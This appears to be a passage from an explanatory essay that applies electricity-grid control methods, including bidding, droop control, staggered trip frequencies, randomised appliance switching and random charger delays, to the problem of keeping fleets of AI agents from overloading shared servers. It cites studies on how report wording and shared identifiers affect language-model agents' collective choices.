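On Bornholm, the market operator had to guess how much demand each price would move, and any error caused an imbalance on the grid. With bidding, companies first commit to an amount and a price. Suppose the grid needs 100 megawatts. One company offers 50 megawatts at 100 euros, a second offers 50 at 150, and a third offers 200 at 180. The operator accepts the first two offers, and the third company does nothing. If the operator had broadcast a price of 200 euros instead, all three might have responded and delivered 300 megawatts.

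Bidding lets the first rounds of the feedback loop take place in the bids, before anyone acts on them, so an overshoot there does no harm. This works only if the bids are accurate. A bid to reduce heating for 15 minutes should include the extra demand that follows, or the rebound will surprise the operator. In Larsen's simulations, markets that ignored this effect had higher costs than markets with no demand response.

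Individual households can't easily bid, partly because Denmark required at least 10 megawatts to take part. Larsen suggests that an aggregator, a company that manages many small devices, could bid for them and take responsibility for the forecast. The aggregator knows its devices better than a market operator does, and can smooth out their response before it reaches the grid. But bidding has costs, and some small plants would contribute nothing if it were the only option. Belgium combines the two approaches by requiring plants above 25 megawatts to bid all their flexibility and letting smaller ones either bid or react to the published price.

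A cloud provider could do much the same by requiring AI agents with large jobs to reserve capacity before moving those jobs, and letting agents with small jobs follow the congestion report. The provider could then use the reservations to see how much load is coming, which it can't learn from the current load. But a reservation helps only if the agent keeps to it, and a language model may change its plan after making one.

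### The same state in different words

A governor reads a number, but a language model reads text, and someone has to choose how that text presents the number. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, tested how much this choice matters. They placed 17 agents at random positions on a circle. At each of 100 steps, every agent read a description of where the others were relative to itself and chose to advance, stay or move back. Nobody told the agents to gather or spread out. A program then moved each agent by a fixed distance, called the coupling, so a larger coupling gave each choice more effect.

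The researchers described the positions in three ways. The first was a summary of six numbers that captured the overall pattern. The other two were histograms, which divided the circle into 24 sections and listed the share of agents in each. One labelled the sections by their centres and the other by their boundaries. To measure alignment, the researchers used

$$r = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{i\theta_j}\right|$$

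where $\theta_j$ is the position of agent $j$ as an angle. The result is 1 when all the agents are at the same point and close to 0 when they are evenly spread. The table shows how many of six runs ended with $r$ at 0.9 or higher.

| Model and coupling | Summary | Histogram, centres | Histogram, boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, 0.08 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 0.15 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.08 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
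| Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.15 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The starting positions and the rules of movement were the same for every description. The GPT agents gathered in every run with the summary and in none with the histograms. At the stronger coupling, the Claude agents did exactly the reverse. An operator who doesn't know which models read a report therefore can't choose a format that is safe for all of them. The experiment didn't include groups that mixed the two models.

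The summary leaves out detail that the histograms contain, so these runs can't separate the effect of wording from the effect of information. To separate them, Ezaki and colleagues froze 48 states and showed each one to GPT many times in every format. The two histograms contain the same information, but 29% of the choices would have had to change for the responses to match. Repeating the same format gave a difference of only about 9%.

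They then kept the summary's six numbers and changed only what surrounded them. Putting the numbers in a table changed about 15% of the choices on average, though in more than half of the states it changed none. Adding irrelevant text changed 41%, more than the average difference between the original three formats. They didn't run groups of agents with these versions, so nobody knows whether layout alone can make a group synchronise.

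For a fleet of language models, the description is part of the gain. Suppose $N$ agents read a report about a server that is $x$ jobs above its target, and each one moves a job away with probability $p$. The fleet's gain is then

$$k = \frac{N\,p(D(x))}{x}$$

where $D(x)$ is the text that describes the gap. Suppose there are 1,000 agents and a gap of 100 jobs. If one wording leads 10% of the agents to move, the gain is 1. If another leads 30% to move, it is 3. Without a delay, the ceiling is 2, so if these gains held at every gap, the swings would die out with the first wording and grow with the second. The server, the agents and the gap are identical in both cases. A new wording can even reverse the response, as the added warning did in the two-road game.

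An operator should therefore test a new template as carefully as an engineer would a new governor setting. A quick check is to show each model states from the fleet's own records, in both the old and new wording, and compare its choices. The test should include states close to balance. When GPT read the summary and the other agents formed two equal and opposite groups, it mostly stayed still. Moving 2% of the weight to one side was enough to make it act, which leaves almost no deadband.

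The quick check can reveal that the gain has changed, but it can't predict what the fleet will do. With the summary, Claude's response to a single cluster of agents had a clear component in the direction that should pull agents together, but the group still didn't gather. The researchers suspect that a shift in the angle of the response prevented it, but they haven't shown this. So the operator also needs to run a group of agents with the new wording, which took 1,700 model requests per run in this experiment.

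## Making each response proportional: droop control

A language model's gain can change with the wording of a report, but under droop control a generator's owner sets its gain in advance:

$$\Delta P = -\frac{P_{\text{rated}}}{R}\cdot\frac{\Delta f}{f_0}$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the change in output, $P_{\text{rated}}$ is the generator's full power, $\Delta f$ is the deviation from the target frequency $f_0$, and $R$ is the droop. With a droop of 5%, a 5% fall in frequency would require an increase in output equal to the generator's full power. On a 50-hertz grid that is a fall of 2.5 hertz, far more than ever occurs on a healthy grid, so generators normally use only a small part of this range.

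### How two generators share 60 megawatts

If two generators of 1,000 and 500 megawatts both have 5% droop, the larger one adds 400 megawatts for each hertz that the frequency falls, and the smaller one adds 200. When demand rises 60 megawatts above supply, the frequency falls until the two have added 60 megawatts between them. It settles at 49.9 hertz, 0.1 hertz below the target, with the larger generator adding 40 megawatts and the smaller one 20.

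Neither generator needs information about the other. Once the frequency settles, it is the same across the grid, so generators with equal droop settings increase their output by the same percentage of their full power, in this case 4%. An owner who wants the smaller generator to contribute more can lower its droop. If the smaller generator's droop were 2.5%, each generator would add 30 megawatts, and the frequency would settle at 49.925 hertz.

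For any number of generators, the final deviation is

$$\Delta f = -\frac{\text{shortfall}}{K_1+K_2+\dots+K_n}$$

where each $K$ is one generator's slope in megawatts per hertz. Motors and other loads that naturally slow down with the frequency add a little to the sum.

As with the shower heater, with droop control alone some deviation has to remain to keep the extra output going. The grid's second layer removes this deviation by raising the generators' settings so they produce the extra 60 megawatts at 50 hertz.

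If every generator kept adjusting until its own error was zero, the generators would work against each other, because no two sensors agree exactly. If one sensor reads 50.01 hertz while the other reads 49.99, one generator would keep lowering its output and the other would keep raising it until one of them reached its limit. Under droop control, such an error in a generator's sensor only shifts that generator's output slightly. For example, if the larger generator's sensor reads 0.01 hertz too low, the generator supplies 41.3 megawatts instead of 40.

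A steeper response leaves a smaller deviation. With 2.5% droop on both generators, the frequency would settle at 49.95 hertz. But this doubles the gain while the valves and turbines stay as slow as before, so it halves the gain margin.

### Deadbands and limits

Real controllers usually ignore very small deviations, and every generator eventually runs out of spare power. If the frequency is $z$ hertz below its target, the response becomes

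$$\Delta P = \min\bigl(P_{\text{spare}},\; K\max(0,\,z-b)\bigr)$$

where $b$ is the edge of the deadband and $P_{\text{spare}}$ is the power the generator still has available.

The deadband reduces wear on the valves but leaves frequency deviations inside the band uncorrected. In this formula, the response starts from zero at the edge of the band. If a controller instead responded to the full deviation once the frequency left the band, its response would jump at the edge, as the Belgian imbalance price can.

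When a generator runs out of spare power, which is called saturation, the others must supply the rest. Without a deadband, if the larger generator had only 30 megawatts to spare, the smaller one would supply the remaining 30 only once the frequency had fallen to 49.85 hertz. Once every generator is at its limit, the slope is zero and the generators can't offset any further shortfall. A fleet that handles small disturbances well can therefore still fail in a large one.

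### The German rule that could have disconnected 9,000 megawatts

For years, German rules required small generators on the low-voltage network to disconnect when the frequency reached 50.2 hertz. ENTSO-E's *Dispersed Generation Impact on CE Region Security* (2014) explains that such rules protect people when a fault cuts a neighbourhood off from the main grid, because its solar panels could keep the local wires live. An unusual frequency is a sign that the neighbourhood has been cut off.

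The rule did no harm while solar power was rare. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from Germany's economics ministry (BMWi), reports that by 2011 about 9,000 megawatts of solar capacity could have shut down at once on a sunny day. The reserve for the whole continental grid could cover only 3,000 megawatts. In terms of droop, the installations did not respond until the frequency reached 50.2 hertz, where their response was infinitely steep. Reducing output helps when the frequency is too high, but shutting down all at once would have overcorrected. If a surplus of 3,000 megawatts had pushed the frequency to the threshold, losing 9,000 would have created a shortage of 6,000.

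ENTSO-E simulated the consequences and found that before the repairs, when small generators were producing a lot of power, the frequency could fall too fast for the first stage of automatic customer disconnections, at 49 hertz, to prevent a collapse.

Germany changed the rule for new installations in 2011, but the old ones kept their settings. The *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), by grid operators and the solar industry, counted about 315,000 installations that needed changing. These had started up since September 2005 and had a capacity above 10 kilowatts, which excluded small rooftop systems on family homes. Technicians would have to visit most of them, because they could often reach only installations well above 100 kilowatts remotely. The study's plan was to convert 8,500 to 11,000 installations a month over about three years, at a total cost of 65 to 175 million euros, or roughly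 200 to 560 euros per installation.

It proposed two remedies. In about a third of the retrofit, covering 4,000 megawatts, the inverters, which convert the panels' current for the grid, would follow a power curve and reduce their output gradually as the frequency rose. The rest would still switch off completely, but at different frequencies. If 9,000 megawatts of installations had trip frequencies spread evenly from 50.2 to 51.2 hertz, each rise of 0.01 hertz would disconnect about 90 megawatts, so the group would respond proportionally even though no single inverter did. ENTSO-E likewise describes disconnection in stages as a way to emulate droop. The installations with different trip frequencies would reconnect at those same frequencies after 30 seconds, so they would also return gradually as the frequency fell.

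The German government made the retrofits compulsory in its System Stability Ordinance. Distribution grid operators had to carry them out and pay for them, and the owners had to cooperate. BMWi describes a second problem at 49.5 hertz, where wind, biomass and other plants with a total capacity of 27,000 megawatts would disconnect. That threshold is more dangerous in one respect, because the plants would stop producing when the grid was already short of power. In December 2014, the cabinet approved an amendment that would require the operators of about 21,000 plants to change their settings.

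Germany could not remove the European risk alone. ENTSO-E expected that, even after the German and Italian retrofits, small generators totaling 8,182 megawatts of capacity across continental Europe would still disconnect at 50.2 hertz. It calculated that the grid could tolerate losing at most 4,500 megawatts of actual output at that threshold, or about 6,000 megawatts of installed capacity. It proposed dividing this allowance among countries in proportion to the capacity they had at risk before any retrofit, so that countries that had already retrofitted generators would not get a smaller share for having done so.

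Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that gradual reduction has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018. It also reports that this has already helped steady the frequency, but doesn't identify the events in which it did. The article draws on the solar industry association and a grid researcher at the Technical University of Braunschweig.

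### When loads take part

A load can follow the same law as a generator by using less power when the frequency falls. If loads with a combined slope of 400 megawatts per hertz joined the two generators in the example, the total slope would rise from 600 to 1,000. The frequency would settle at 49.94 hertz, and the loads would cover 24 of the 60 megawatts.

Kasis, Devane and Lestas (2016) proved in *Primary frequency regulation with load-side participation* that loads can share the work with the least total inconvenience using only the frequency they measure locally. Each load cuts its consumption until the inconvenience of cutting one more unit matches a value set by the frequency. A load for which cutting is twice as inconvenient therefore responds to frequency with half the slope. Since the frequency is the same for all loads, cutting one more unit becomes equally inconvenient for each of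 them, and shifting cuts from one load to another could not lower the total. The proof assumes that each additional cut is more inconvenient than the last.

Kasis and colleagues also worked out when such a grid is stable. Loads that respond immediately act as extra damping. In their model, a generator whose output follows the frequency with a single lag is safe at any slope. A real turbine has at least two lags, because the valve takes time to move and the steam takes time to act, so a steep slope may be unsafe. Earlier research had required the slope to stay below the damping at the same point on the grid, which is a form of the small-gain condition. They proved that a less strict condition is enough, and engineers can check it at each location separately, without adding up the slopes across the grid. A load that waits several seconds before responding may not meet it.

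European rules rely on local measurements too. ENTSO-E's *Demand Response* (2021) gives guidance for appliances that store heat or cold, such as refrigerators and water heaters. Each device has to detect the deviation itself. The rules don't allow an external signal to trigger the response, because it might arrive late or not at all.

In continental Europe, ENTSO-E recommends that appliances start reducing their demand at 49.8 hertz, where the generators' ordinary reserve is fully in use. They should reach their full response at 49 hertz, before the grid starts cutting off customers who would notice. In Britain, the recommended range is 49.5 to 48.8 hertz. The wide deadband also ensures that the ordinary reserve responds before the appliances do. Devices under contract to provide that reserve don't need the wide deadband.

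ENTSO-E wants the same settings across each connected grid, since power would otherwise shift between regions when some loads respond and others wait. The sensors can be inexpensive. They may be off by up to 0.05 hertz in either direction, because ENTSO-E expects these errors to cancel out over many devices. For appliances that switch off at a threshold, the errors could help by spreading the switching over a tenth of a hertz.

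The guidance also recommends starting cautiously, with new appliances responding only in emergencies. Later models could have narrower deadbands as operators gained experience. Households replace such devices about every ten years, so operators could revise the settings for new models every three years without having to update appliances already in homes, which would avoid an expensive retrofit like Germany's.

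### Appliances that can only switch on or off

A refrigerator compressor is either on or off, so it can't run at 97% of its power. It could switch when the grid frequency crosses a fixed threshold, but *Primary frequency regulation in power grids with on-off loads* (Kasis, Monshizadeh and Lestas, 2019) shows that a single threshold can cause chattering, or extremely rapid switching. When a load switches on to absorb surplus power, it may pull the frequency back below the threshold, which switches it off again.

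The usual fix is hysteresis, which means using separate thresholds for switching on and off. The gap between them must be at least as wide as the frequency change the load causes. On a grid with a total slope of 600 megawatts per hertz, a 60-megawatt load changes the frequency by 0.1 hertz. Suppose a surplus holds the frequency at 50.22 hertz, and the load switches on above 50.20 and off below 50.15. Once on, the load pulls the frequency towards 50.12, so it switches off, the frequency rises again, and the cycle repeats. If the load switched off only below 50.10, it would stay on.

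A wide enough gap guarantees that a steady state exists, but not that the grid will reach it. In simulations by Kasis and colleagues, loads with hysteresis could still cycle indefinitely. They therefore propose letting some loads switch on to help but not off again, and restricting more loads this way as the grid's total demand rises. This removes the cycles, but the loads then need an estimate of total demand as well as the local frequency. They also warn that requiring the frequency to stay past a threshold for some time before a load switches may leave the grid with no steady state.

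Chance offers another way to get a proportional response from on-off devices. Vrettos, Ziras and Andersson (2016), in *Fast and Reliable Primary Frequency Reserves From Refrigerators with Decentralized Stochastic Control*, set the fraction of refrigerators that should be running:

$$D = D_0 + D_r\,\frac{\Delta f}{\Delta f_{\max}}$$

$D_0$ is the usual fraction, $D_r$ is the largest change the group is committed to provide, and $\Delta f_{\max}$ is the frequency deviation at which it must provide the full change, for example 0.2 hertz. Each refrigerator calculates how much $D$ has changed since the previous second, converts the change into a probability, and draws a random number to decide whether to switch.

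For example, suppose 30% of 100,000 refrigerators normally run, and the promised change is 10 percentage points. If the frequency falls by 0.1 hertz, 25% should run, so each of the 30,000 running refrigerators switches off with a probability of one in six, and about 5,000 do. If the frequency then stays at that level, no more refrigerators switch under the rule. If it returns to normal, each of the 75,000 refrigerators that are off switches on with a probability of one in fifteen, so about 5,000 start running again.

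This is accurate only when the group is large. With 100,000 refrigerators, the number that switch off typically varies by about 65, or 1.3% of the intended 5,000. With 1,000 refrigerators, it varies by about 13% of the intended number. *Low-complexity decentralized algorithm for aggregate load control of thermostatic loads* (Tindemans and Strbac, 2020) also measures how accuracy depends on group size, using a different decentralised method. In its simulations, control remained robust when people opened refrigerator doors at random.

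Vrettos and colleagues had to correct for the behaviour of real compressors, which can draw up to 25% more power while starting and must stay on or off for a minimum time after switching. The refrigerators that are free to switch therefore need a higher probability of switching, to make up for those that aren't. The response also fades as the refrigerators warm up or cool down and their thermostats take over, so the controller gradually moves the temperature limits. They decided against making the probability depend on how recently a refrigerator had switched, because this tended to synchronise the group.

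The refrigerators don't need to communicate from second to second, but they must all use the same value of $D_r$, set in advance. A reserve market typically fixes that amount weekly or daily. The method performed well in simulations with real frequency data, but the study did not test it on physical refrigerators.

### Data centres that adjust their power

Computers are easier to adjust than compressors. *OpenG2G* (Chung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that connects data centres running language models to a local electricity network. The simulator replays measurements of the power, speed and response time of real models on real processors. Its controllers adjust the batch size, the number of requests a model processes together. A smaller batch uses less power but produces less text per second.

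Here the signal is voltage, which should stay within 5% of its normal value. Every second, the droop controller looks for the worst violation on the network and updates

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 50\,p_t$$

where $x$ is the base-2 logarithm of the batch size and $p$ is the size of the violation, positive when the voltage is too low. If the voltage is 6% below normal, it is 1% outside the permitted range, so $p$ is 0.01 and $x$ falls by 0.5 each second. Two seconds of this halve the batch size. The controller also has a small deadband, fixed upper and lower limits, and a rule against enlarging the batch when responses are already too slow. *GPU-to-Grid* (2026) describes an earlier droop method for graphics processors that ignored response time and throughput.

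Chung and colleagues call this droop, but unlike in a governor's rule, each correction adds to the previous ones. A governor's output depends on the current deviation, so it returns to its old level when the deviation disappears. Here, the batch stays small after the voltage is back within its range, until the voltage becomes too high. This probably explains some of the lost throughput.

The researchers compared droop with a more sophisticated controller that estimates how each data centre's power affects voltages across the network. They tested the controllers in 50 one-hour scenarios on each of three networks. They added up every violation over time and across the network, so a point 1% outside the range for 100 seconds counts as 1.

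| Data centres on the network | Violation without control | With droop | With the network-aware controller | Throughput lost with droop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 19.5 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 22% |
| Two | 14.6 | 7.9 | 2.6 | 15% |
| Four | 35.2 | 29.7 | 5.7 | 18% |

Droop control removed 93% of the voltage violation with one data centre but only 16% with four. Voltage differs from place to place, but all the sites reacted together to the worst reading anywhere on the network. A data centre might therefore cut its power to correct a voltage it could barely influence. Frequency doesn't have this problem, because changing the load by a megawatt has almost the same effect on it wherever the load is.

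The comparison somewhat exaggerates droop's weakness. The researchers used the same slope on all three networks but tuned some of the other controllers' settings for each one. They also kept only scenarios in which the network-aware controller removed at least 70% of the violation. The networks also differ in ways other than their number of data centres.

Tests on physical computers support the idea that data centres can adjust their power accurately. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial in London in which grid partners sent instructions, some without warning, to a cluster of 96 graphics processors. The cluster met all of its more than 200 power targets. In one emergency test, it cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds by limiting the processors' power and delaying less important jobs, while the most important jobs kept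 nearly their full speed. Many of the researchers work for Emerald AI, whose software controlled the cluster. The trial shows that a cluster can carry out a proportional response, but because the grid partners chose the targets, it does not show that the cluster would be stable if it calculated them from the grid's frequency.

The slope at the processor also differs from the slope at the electricity meter. Constantinescu and Atienza point out that cooling equipment doesn't slow down in proportion to the computers. A site that ignores this can miss its promised change by 4 to 7 percentage points. Their controller followed a changing power target to within about 2% for two steady workloads, but was off by 11% when the work came in bursts.

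In all these systems, conventional software or a trained controller decided how much power to use. The language models were part of the load and were not asked to read the grid signal or choose a response. The results are good evidence that AI computing can respond in proportion, but they provide little evidence about whether an AI agent would choose to.

### A droop rule for AI agents

For a fleet of agents that share servers, the equivalent of frequency could be a load index, such as the number of requests per minute above a target. Suppose 1,000 agents each want to send 10 requests a minute, but the target for the whole fleet is 9,000. If each agent cuts its rate by 0.0005 requests a minute for every excess request, the fleet's slope is 0.5, meaning that together the agents cut half a request for every excess one. The excess then settles at about 667 requests a minute instead of 1,000,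 so some of the error remains, as it does on the grid.

A slope of 4 would bring the excess down to 200. But if the agents apply the whole cut one minute after reading the index, any slope above 1 makes the excess swing more and more widely until the agents reach their limits. On the grid, inertia keeps the frequency from jumping as soon as generators change their output. Agents could get a similar effect by moving only part of the way to their new rate each minute. If they move a fifth of the way, a slope of 4 takes the excess from 1,000 to 200 in the first minute and keeps it there. With an older index, the agents would need smaller steps or a gentler slope.

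An agent with a single job can cut its load to 97% on average by running the job with a probability of 97% and otherwise waiting. It can also do only part of the job, for instance by searching fewer documents. Ordinary software, rather than the language model, should probably draw the random number. In the two-road game, nearly all the GPT agents made the same choice day after day when they had the warning, so a language model may not act randomly just because its instructions ask it to. Each agent also needs its own random numbers, or they may all pause in the same minute.

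The refrigerators' rules would be useful here too. If agents switched only when the index changed, they would avoid interrupting jobs every minute. If half the agents are running jobs they can't interrupt, the other half have to pause twice as often to produce the same cut.

Agents also need a measurement they can trust. Unlike the grid frequency, the total load on a provider's servers is usually visible only to the provider. An agent's owner who suspects the provider of exaggerating the load has a reason to ignore the index. If agents relied on their own waiting times instead, they would no longer share the work evenly.

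The agents' effort has to be adjustable as well. The London cluster could protect important jobs because it had information about which ones could wait. An AI agent could choose for its owner which jobs to slow down, while a fixed rule sets the total reduction. Variations in the model's wording and behaviour would then have much less influence on the fleet's gain. But if every job has a close deadline, the agents reach saturation immediately and droop control has no room to adjust their effort.

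Finally, someone has to limit the total slope. The provider could publish a permitted cut per agent and recalculate it as agents join, but it would also need a way to enforce it. In the example with a slope of 4, if a quarter of the agents ignored the rule, the total slope would fall to 3 and the excess would settle at 250 instead of 200. Those agents would keep their full rate while everyone else cut theirs further. A provider can prevent this by limiting the requests it accepts from each agent, but on a public road or in a market, preventing it would take a common rule and someone with the authority to impose it.

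## Spreading responses over time: staggering and random delay

Droop control sets the size of each controller's response but not its timing. If a thousand AI agents each make a small cut in the same second, their combined cut is still a step change. Germany's retrofit made its solar installations respond at different frequencies. An operator can also spread responses over time by assigning each controller its own moment or having each one wait for a random period. Random delay takes less organising because it doesn't require a list of the controllers or communication between them.

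### Britain's rule for car chargers

The UK Government's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require electric car chargers in Britain to wait a random time, by default up to 600 seconds, before they start charging or change their power. A charger must draw a new delay, to the nearest second, each time. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow remote changes to the maximum.

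The delay does not apply if the user has overridden it, if another device such as a smart meter has already applied an equivalent one, or if a third party is controlling the charger to help balance the grid. Some balancing services have to work within seconds, so a ten-minute wait would be too long. The regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards, said in *Complying with the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2022) that it also did not intend to enforce the delay when a charger follows the output of the owner's solar panels or battery, or when it cuts its power to keep a building within its connection limit. The rule covers home and workplace chargers sold in Great Britain since 30 June 2022, but not public chargers or those of 50 kilowatts or more.

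The Department for Transport proposed the rule in its 2019 consultation, *Electric Vehicle Smart Charging*, which gave the example of many chargers responding to a price signal at the same time. Smart meters already had a random offset, adjustable from 0 to 30 minutes, and electricity suppliers had to set an offset of up to 10 minutes. Many respondents supported the rule but worried that drivers would dislike waiting. In its 2021 reply, the UK Government chose a default of 10 minutes with an override, and said the default might have to increase as electric cars became more common.

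BEIS (2021), the business and energy department of the time, described the danger in its impact assessment of the regulations. In the Electric Nation trial, drivers who had chosen to postpone charging all started at 22:00, causing a surge larger than the usual peak at the end of the rush hour. It stayed within the substation's limit, probably because other demand was low by then. The regulations could cause similar surges. They require a charger to have preset charging hours outside the weekday peaks, unless it comes with a flexible tariff or a similar agreement. The evening peak ends at 22:00, so manufacturers that choose the earliest permitted evening start will all preset 22:00.

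The trial shows the problem, but not that ten minutes of random delay solves it. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much the delay has smoothed demand since 2022. BEIS listed grid stability as a benefit but gave it no monetary value, and reported that very few chargers then on sale had the delay function. A later UK Government impact assessment mentions a process evaluation of the regulations, but such evaluations usually examine how people carry out a rule, not its effect on the grid.

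The UK government has since proposed extending the random delay from chargers to electric heating and home batteries, in draft regulations whose consultation closed on 5 February 2026. The aggregate delay would be up to ten minutes and would apply where there is a risk of herding, which means many devices acting together. BEAMA, a trade association of electrical manufacturers, objected to including home heating and wanted the delay to operate only where the risk is genuine.

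### What ten minutes does to 1,400 megawatts

Suppose 200,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each are waiting for a cheap rate that begins at midnight. Without a delay, they add 1,400 megawatts at once, slightly more than the sudden load in the simulation of a British-sized grid described earlier. If each charger waits a random time, spread evenly between 0 and 600 seconds, they add 140 megawatts a minute. About 333 chargers start each second, and chance typically changes that number by only about 18, so the load rises in nearly a straight line. Automatic reserves that reach full output within five minutes have time to follow it.

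By ten past twelve, however, the load is 1,400 megawatts higher with or without the delay. The delay makes the load rise more slowly but doesn't lower the final load, because each car charges for much longer than ten minutes. With the delay, the surge in the Electric Nation trial would probably have reached almost the same height a few minutes later. If a substation can't carry that load, the starts can be spread over hours instead, using a schedule or cheap rates that begin at different times for different customers. When each car charges for two hours and the starts are spread over four, at most half the cars charge at the same time, and the peak is 700 megawatts.

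The load also rises faster with more chargers. A million of them would add 700 megawatts a minute if their starts were spread over ten minutes, or 233 if spread over thirty, the longest delay the regulations require chargers to support. Bringing the rate back to 140 megawatts a minute would take a spread of fifty minutes.

The delay inconveniences drivers only slightly. A car starts charging five minutes late on average, and from then on it has received about 0.6 kilowatt-hours less than it would have without the delay.

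### Staggering the return

The end of an interruption is a common signal too. If a fleet stops gradually but resumes all at once, the sudden change in load still happens, only later. The British rule covers both stopping and resuming, because a charger draws a separate delay for each increase or decrease. The government gave recovery from power cuts as one of its reasons. In a planned one-hour interruption, individual chargers would be off for between 50 and 70 minutes. The delay makes very short interruptions less effective. If the grid needs less load for five minutes, only half of the chargers will have reacted by the end of that time.

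How long the return should take depends on the backlog. Suppose a group of servers can process 1,000 jobs a minute, and AI agents normally send 800. After a ten-minute outage, 8,000 jobs are waiting, and 800 new ones still arrive every minute. The servers have room for only 200 extra jobs a minute, so clearing the backlog takes at least 40 minutes. If the agents spread their return over ten minutes, the servers receive 1,600 jobs a minute and have to reject 600 of them.

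In general, if agents normally send $a$ jobs a minute and the servers can process $c$, the return from an outage of length $D$ has to last at least

$$S = D\,\frac{a}{c-a}$$

When servers run at 90% of capacity, the return from a ten-minute outage must be spread over an hour and a half. A ten-minute delay that works well on quiet servers may therefore be far too short on busy ones.

Software engineers usually prevent repeated waves of retries, like those in the backup-provider test described earlier, by adding a random delay, called jitter, to the wait before each new attempt. Programs also commonly lengthen the wait after every failure, which spreads the retries out further until the servers can handle them, without any agent having to measure the backlog.

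### The cost of waiting inside a feedback loop

Congestion reports and imbalance prices change as chargers respond to them, so any wait before responding adds delay to the feedback loop. A tariff fixed the day before has no such loop, so late responses can't make it oscillate.

Take a fleet that continuously corrects a gap $x$ with a gain of $k$, as the bather at the shower did. If the agents' delays are spread evenly from 0 to $T$, the fleet as a whole responds to the average gap over the last $T$ minutes:

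$$\frac{dx(t)}{dt} = -\frac{k}{T}\int_0^T x(t-s)\,ds$$

The table compares this with fleets in which every agent has the same delay.

| Delays | Swings fade if | Highest gain when $T$ is 10 minutes (per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| All $T$ | $kT < \pi/2$ | 0.157 |
| All $T/2$ | $kT < \pi$ | 0.314 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to $T$ | $kT < \pi^2/2$ | 0.493 |

The third limit comes from looking for a swing that keeps exactly the same size. Averaging a regular wave over the last $T$ minutes produces a smaller wave that lags $T/2$ behind. To sustain the swing, this lag has to be a quarter of a cycle, so a full cycle lasts $2T$. The average then covers half a cycle, and its peak is only $2/\pi$, or 64%, of the original wave's. A wave with this period changes at a rate of up to $\pi/T$ times its size, and the fleet's correction has to match that:

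$$k\cdot\frac{2}{\pi} = \frac{\pi}{T}$$

This gives $kT = \pi^2/2$, or about 4.93.

If every agent instead waits exactly $T/2$, the oscillation at the stability limit has the same period, but the correction arrives at full strength. Spreading the delays therefore allows 57% more gain than a common delay with the same mean. During a fast swing, the responses of agents with short delays and those with long delays partly cancel, which weakens the total response when it would do harm. Customers who respond to the average frequency over two seconds benefit from the same effect.

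Even so, agents that respond immediately are better for stability than agents that wait. Suppose a congestion report is two minutes old when agents read it, and the fleet corrects the gap at a rate of half its size per minute, a gain of 0.5. With a two-minute delay, the loop is stable at gains below 0.785, so the swings fade. If the operator adds a random delay of up to ten minutes, that limit falls to 0.28 and the swings grow. If the added delay is at most one minute, the limit is 0.64 and the loop stays stable.

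An operator can get a quick, slightly cautious estimate by adding half the maximum random delay to the existing delay and using the ordinary shower limit. In these two cases, that gives 0.22 instead of 0.28, and 0.63 instead of 0.64. Random delay therefore works well against a synchronised step, but it can make an oscillation worse.

### Reading the signal again before acting

Whether an agent decides before or after waiting makes a large difference. In the calculation above, each agent reads the signal, decides on its response and then waits, so it acts on old information. It could instead wait first and read the signal only when its turn comes.

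Suppose a server is 200 jobs above its target, and 1,000 agents each have one job on it that they will move away if they see any excess. If they all decide at the start and then each wait a random time of up to ten minutes before moving, all 1,000 jobs still leave, and the server gradually falls to 800 below its target. If each agent instead waits first and then checks the load, about 100 check each minute. After about two minutes, 200 jobs have left, and the remaining 800 agents see no excess and leave their jobs where they are.

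This assumes the report is live. If it is one minute old, another 100 or so agents leave before it shows that the excess is gone. If the provider updates it only every ten minutes, all 1,000 agents read the same figure during their turns and leave as before. Staggered reading works only if the report changes several times while the agents take their turns.

The same method helps when agents act in rounds. A fleet with a gain of 3 and no delay is above the ceiling of 2, so its swings grow. If a third of the agents act in each round, all using the current report, the gain per round is 1 and the fleet closes the gap in a single round.

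The British regulations control only when a charger changes its power, and do not require it to check the price again after waiting. With a fixed tariff, a second check would make no difference.

### One identifier, one choice

Staggering relies on controllers acting independently. A charger's random-number generator can ensure this, but language models may not choose independently even when they run separately and can't communicate. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave groups of four agents a task in which about a third of the group should participate. Each agent chose whether to join, and the group's loss was

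$$(f-q)^2$$

where $f$ is the fraction that joined and $q$ is the target of one third. The prompt didn't ask for random choices or tell the agents how many they were.

Most versions of the prompt contained an identifier, a string of 32 digits and letters like those that software attaches to agents and records. It had no bearing on the task, but models that reasoned before answering used it to decide whether to join. GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly treated the identifier as a large number and joined if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range, as any identifier starting with a digit from 0 to 4 does. Other models relied more on whether the number was divisible by three. The three models tested with reasoning switched off followed neither rule.

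When each agent had its own random identifier, the groups' losses were close to those of independent draws. When all four agents in a group shared an identifier, they usually made the same choice. Sol's groups were unanimous 91% of the time and Gemini's 88%, compared with about 20% for independent choices. The average participation rate hardly changed, so an operator who checked only that rate would have missed the problem.

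The formula for the traders' correlated errors also gives the expected loss here, with $q(1-q)$ as the variance of a single choice. For four agents and a target of one third, the expected loss is 0.056 if they choose independently and 0.222 if they always agree. The groups with shared identifiers lost 0.21 and 0.19, more than the 0.111 they would have lost if nobody had ever joined. With 1,000 agents, the expected loss would fall to about 0.0002 for independent choices but stay at 0.222 for unanimous ones. These last two figures are calculated from the formula, since Ezaki and colleagues tested only groups of four.

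The agreement depended on the shared identifier, since identical prompts alone did not produce it. Without any identifier, Sol's groups were unanimous 39% of the time, close to the 33% expected from its average rate.

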